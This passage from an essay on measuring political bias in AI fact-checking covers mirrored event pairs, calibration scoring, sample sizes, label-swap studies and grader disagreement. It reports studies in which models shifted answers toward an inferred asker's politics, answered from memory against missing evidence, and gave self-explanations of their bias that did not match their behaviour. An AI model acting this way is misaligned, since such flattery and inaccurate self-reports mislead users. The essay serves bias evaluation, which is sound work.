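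Squaring the errors removes their direction, so a model can get a poor score for A by believing A's claims too readily or by doubting them too much. The tester should also report the average of *p* − *o* for each side. If a model gives a probability of 90% to claims that prove true 70% of the time, that average is +0.20, which means the model believes the claims too readily.

### One mirrored pair with numbers

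To compare the sides fairly, the tester would write each invented event twice, changing only the political side. In one version of the shooting, the driver belongs to a march for abortion rights, and in the other to a march against abortion. The claim to be ruled on is that the car was turning away from the officer, which helps whichever movement the driver belonged to.

The model reads five packets of progressively stronger evidence, each many times. People who do not know which march it was have estimated a fair probability for each packet, and they consider "supported" justified at 90% or above. All the numbers are invented, and the model never answers "refuted".

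| Strongest evidence in the packet | Fair probability | "Supported" when the march is for abortion rights | "Supported" when the march is against abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One witness | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| Two witnesses | 70% | 20% | 5% |
| Tyre marks | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| A partly blocked video | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| The officer's recording | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence threshold for each version, *T*, is the lowest fair probability at which the model answers "supported" at least half the time. The difference between the sides is

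*T*(against abortion) − *T*(for abortion rights) = 90 − 80 = 10 percentage points

The model therefore requires more evidence to accept the anti-abortion marchers' account. If it treated the two versions alike, the difference would be close to zero.

A false ruling is a directional verdict that the evidence does not justify at that hour, even if it later proves correct. A missed ruling is a non-directional verdict when the evidence justifies a directional one. On the first three packets, the model makes false rulings 25% of the time for the abortion-rights march and 8% for the anti-abortion march. On the last two, it misses rulings 7.5% of the time for the abortion-rights march and 25% for the anti-abortion march.

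A tester who counted only false rulings might praise the model for its care with the anti-abortion march. Adding the two kinds of error would hide the slant because the totals are close, at 18% and 15% of all answers.

The probabilities show the same slant. Suppose that after reading about the tyre marks the model gives 80% in the abortion-rights version and 60% in the other. If the car was in fact turning away, the Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16. If it was not, they are 0.64 and 0.36, and the model looks better on the version where it was too doubtful. One event therefore proves little. Over many events with a fair probability of 80%, the averages would be

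abortion rights: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

anti-abortion: 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20

The tester would also need pairs in which the claim hurts the marchers and pairs about subjects other than policing. If a model distrusts all police statements, that would not affect the comparison here, because both versions contain the same statement from the same police chief.

Mirrored pairs of real people work less well for testing factual rulings. Phan and colleagues paired subjects with matching roles, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. These pairs suit a comparison of tone, but the facts about Obama and Reagan differ, so a fair model will often give different verdicts on claims about them.

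### How many items a test needs

Small tests can't distinguish a modest bias from chance. Suppose a model makes false rulings on 20% of items for one side and 30% for the other. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). If the two sides' items are unrelated, the number needed for each side is

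*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 293

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power, and 0.25 is the average of the two error rates. By comparison, NewsGuard's August 2025 audit used 30 answers from each chatbot. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 20% versus 25%, takes far more items, about 1,094 per side.

Several claims about one event are not fully independent, because a model that misreads the event may get them all wrong. If each event supplied five claims and their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the required number of claims would rise by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 527 per side.

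Mirrored pairs can reduce the number needed, because the tester compares two versions of the same item. Suppose the model rules falsely on both versions in 18% of pairs, on only the first in 2% and on only the second in 12%. The error rates are still 20% and 30%, but about 108 pairs would be enough. Testing for missed rulings requires separate items in which the evidence does justify a verdict.

### Scoring facts and words separately

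A model could pass all these checks on its verdicts and still slant its prose, so the tester should also score its choice of facts. One way is to count how many of each side's slanted facts an answer reproduces, as Lai and colleagues did. Scoring is simpler in a mirrored pair because both packets contain the same facts. If the model mentions the unreleased recording in one version but omits it from the other, and this repeatedly favors the same political side, the omission is hard to defend.

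Tests for partisanship should also measure emphasis. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) scores answers on which arguments they cover, how much priority each argument gets and how fully it is developed. It also records where arguments appear and whether the answer asserts one side's more firmly. On 28 contested topics, all eight models tested gave more emphasis to economically left-wing and socially libertarian arguments. The study covered political arguments rather than disputed facts, but the same measures could show whether a model gives the police account one clause and the witnesses' account a paragraph.

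Testers should score hedging separately because it can differ even when the verdicts match. *Clash of Languages* had 11 models argue for and against political propositions. The models hedged more when arguing against, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and they did so in every language tested. They also refused to argue against a proposition almost three times as often as they refused to argue for one, but three models accounted for most of those refusals, so an average across models would misrepresent the others. Arguing against a proposition was not consistently the left-wing or right-wing position, so a tester has to record which party each position helps.

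The tester should keep the scores separate, because averaging them would let a model make up for a false ruling about the car with well-balanced wording.

### What happens when researchers change the labels

Peters and colleagues ran the academic test that comes closest to exchanging party names. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash what positions German and Dutch parties took on policy statements from official voter guides. They gave each model a passage about the party's position, and varied the test by removing the passage, making it vague or adding another that contradicted it. In some runs they also replaced the party's name with a label such as "Party A".

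Removing the names changed little when the evidence was clear. The main exception was GPT-5.4, which softened German parties' language less without the names. The far-right AfD benefited most. When the evidence was vague, most parties' scores for faithfulness and calibration improved slightly without names, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen did worse on BSW, a new party. Exchanging names therefore did not reveal one consistent political bias.

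Names can also help a model answer correctly. When Peters and colleagues removed all the evidence, GPT-5.4 declined to state a position every time. Claude and Qwen usually noted that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway, and 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. *Polistemics* counts these answers as failures because the evidence did not support them, which is a sensible rule for a test of calibration. But the matches show that a name can help a model recall a party's real position, so a different answer without the name is not necessarily a sign of prejudice.

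The study covers party positions, not disputed events, and AI judges scored the answers without further human checks. It found that when passages about German parties contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often followed the first one, but they did not do so for Dutch parties. A test of factual rulings should therefore shuffle the order of its passages.

Other researchers have varied what models are told about the speaker. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 ratings of 4,800 statements from four models. The models largely agreed with one another when they were not given the source. All four agreed less with the same statements when these were attributed to Chinese people, and DeepSeek's agreement fell the most. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025)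 gave models political statements with the speaker's name, party, both or neither. The party label changed the models' accuracy but did not clearly help them judge whether a statement was true.

Whether a source label should matter depends on which part of the answer it changes. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, swapped "high trust" and "low trust" labels on sources without changing the text or the sources' names. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models became less confident when trust fell and more confident when it rose, as they should. But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to 50% from a model trained for fact-checking.

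Most of the changed verdicts moved to or from "not enough information". Su and colleagues want verdicts to depend only on the content of the evidence, but they accept that another system might reasonably withhold a verdict when it has only unreliable sources. Reversals are much harder to justify, because if every source becomes less trustworthy, a model has reason to doubt its conclusion but not to adopt the opposite one. A test of party labels should likewise report reversals and withheld verdicts separately.

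### The Election Truth Alliance's test of 45 models

In October 2026 the Election Truth Alliance, an advocacy group, published a much larger label test. *Change One Label, Flip the Verdict* (2026) describes showing 45 models from 19 companies three charts of precinct results from Georgia's 2024 presidential election. One set of charts named the election and the other had no identifying details. Models often called the pattern suspicious when the charts were unlabelled, but most shifted towards explaining it by ordinary politics or demographics when the election was named.

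The group has a stake in this result. It publishes reports that question the 2024 election, and it ran the test partly because readers had been asking chatbots about those reports and sending it the replies. If the chatbots are biased, their criticism of the reports counts for less. *His model was built to detect voter fraud* (Walker and Huseman, 2026) says the group reported raising more than $422,000 in 2025 and has sued over Pennsylvania's results. The group describes itself as nonpartisan, but one of its founders wrote on the day after the election that "we are gonna prove" Donald Trump had cheated. This doesn't make the test wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat it.

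The group defines bias as a consistent change in how a model treats equivalent content when only a real-world identifier differs. It points out that the identifier may have no logical bearing on the statistical pattern, which is the same in both sets of charts. But the models were also judging what had caused the pattern, and the name of the election is relevant to that judgment.

Officials audited the election labeled "Georgia 2024." According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024), counties counted 442 batches of ballots by hand. The totals matched exactly in 381 batches, and the differences in the other 61 were within the margin expected for a hand count. The office's *Raffensperger Certifies Presidential Election Following Comprehensive Audits* (2024) puts the hand count at more than 700,000 ballots and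 says a separate audit used text-recognition software on every ballot cast. The Carter Center, a nonprofit that observed part of the hand count, reports that the count confirmed Trump's victory.

A short calculation shows how much this information should matter. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the claim that somebody altered the count enough to change the winner, and the charts are three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Without the label, the charts raise the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

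The hand count had a risk limit of 5%, so if the reported winner had been wrong, the audit would have had at most a 5% chance of confirming the result. A confirmation is therefore about 20 times as likely if the winner was right, and the odds that the winner was wrong fall to 3 to 80, a probability of 3.6%. The model gave the charts the same weight in both cases but reached very different conclusions. The audit is weaker evidence against other kinds of fraud, such as ineligible people voting, because a hand count checks the totals but not who cast the ballots.

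Labeling the charts as American also gives an AI model good reason to treat them as less suspicious than charts from an unknown country. The charts show many precincts with both high turnout and high support for one candidate, which election researchers treat as a possible sign of fraud. In the United States, this pattern can also mean that one party's supporters were keener to vote. Three political scientists tested a related fraud-detection model, which the group has cited in support of its claims about Pennsylvania, on simulated elections with no fraud. According to Walker and Huseman, it still produced fraud estimates similar to those for Pennsylvania.

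Some of the faults the Election Truth Alliance reports would still be real. It says that models shown the label described established forensic methods as claims circulating online, although researchers had published those methods in peer-reviewed journals. That description would be wrong whatever an audit in Georgia found. The group also found that models' explanations of their own bias did not match their behaviour, and it sensibly advises people to judge models by what they do.

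The group acknowledges that its study can't separate the effects of safety training from other causes. A few more conditions would help:

| What the model sees | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled charts | The starting point |
| Unlabelled charts with a description of the audits | Whether information about the audits is enough to change the answer |
| Charts labelled "Georgia 2024" | Whether the name has any further effect |
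| The same charts labelled "Georgia 2020" | Whether the answer depends on which party won |

If the second and third conditions produced similar answers, the label probably worked by making models recall the audits. If the label made models much more dismissive than the audits did, there would have to be another explanation, such as a general habit of defending official results. The last condition tests for partisanship, because Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 and a hand count confirmed that result too. Dismissing doubts about both elections equally might show excessive trust in officials, but it would not favour a party.

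### Separating prior beliefs from new evidence

Mirrored pairs have the same problem. There may be good evidence that police are more likely to fire wrongly at one kind of march than the other. If so, swapping the marches would change the probability that a nonpartisan model should start with.

The tester can allow for different starting beliefs by asking the model for a probability before and after it reads the evidence, then dividing the later odds by the earlier ones. Suppose a model moves from 50% to 80% in one version, and from 20% to 50% in the other. Its final answers are 30 points apart, but the evidence multiplied the odds by 4 both times, so the model weighed the evidence equally and only its starting points differed. The tester can then ask whether real data justify that difference. If they don't, the model is still biased, but in its background beliefs rather than its evidence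 threshold.

This method depends on the model reporting its beliefs honestly and consistently. It also can't remove all prior knowledge from the second step, because the model's background beliefs may affect how much it trusts each witness.

### Recognised events and guessed askers

Testers can invent pairs of events that differ only in political side, but models may behave differently when a story is plainly made up. Real events avoid that problem, but no two are alike. The two crowds that Grok misdated, in Boston and London, differed in country, source and the availability of other footage. A good test would include both invented and real events and check whether the results agree.

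A model tested on real events may also remember the outcome. *LiveFact* checks for this by replacing the names in the claims and evidence with fictional ones. Its "overturn rate" is the share of items on which the verdict changes. A high rate suggests that the model was relying on memory, but Pavlíček and colleagues found that some verdicts change even when a model receives the same request twice. A tester should therefore repeat the original items and compare the share of verdicts that change with the overturn rate.

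Models may also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models opinion survey questions with and without a description of the user. When the user was described as a conservative Republican, the models that had leaned furthest left shifted right the most. With no description, the models predicted that the asker wanted an answer typical of a Democrat. A test that never mentions the user may therefore partly measure the model's prediction about who runs such tests. Factual rulings may shift less than answers to opinion surveys, but a tester could easily check by asking each question three times, with the user described as a Democrat, described as a Republican and not described at all.

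### When graders and experts disagree

A grader that shares a chatbot's slant may not notice it. The proposed test limits this risk because software can compare verdicts and probabilities without judging the prose. To grade omissions and wording, the tester could hide the party names and use human graders from both sides. Using several AI graders would not fully solve the problem. When the three that Peters and colleagues used checked whether a model had softened a party's language, they passed between 83% and 91% of answers, so the choice of grader alone could shift the result by 8 percentage points.

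Experts are fallible too, and they agreed only modestly on factual claims in NewsBench. Wilde and colleagues had a senior fact-checker review more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and other experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge's verdict was either right or defensible because the claim was ambiguous. Annotators of the standard dataset, AVeriTeC, agreed fairly well overall (kappa of 0.62), but Xu notes that nobody reported how well they agreed on "conflicting evidence", the label that matters most for many disputed events.

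The tester could ask each expert for a probability and publish the range, instead of forcing the experts to agree. If five experts who read the same packet gave estimates between 40% and 90%, marking a model wrong for an estimate of 60% would be unfair.

This disagreement matters less when the test uses mirrored pairs. Experts may never agree on whether tyre marks and two witnesses are enough to rule on the car's path, but both versions contain the same evidence, so the answer should not depend on whose march it was. The disagreement still matters for deciding whether a model rules too early for both sides, because comparing the sides can't detect that.
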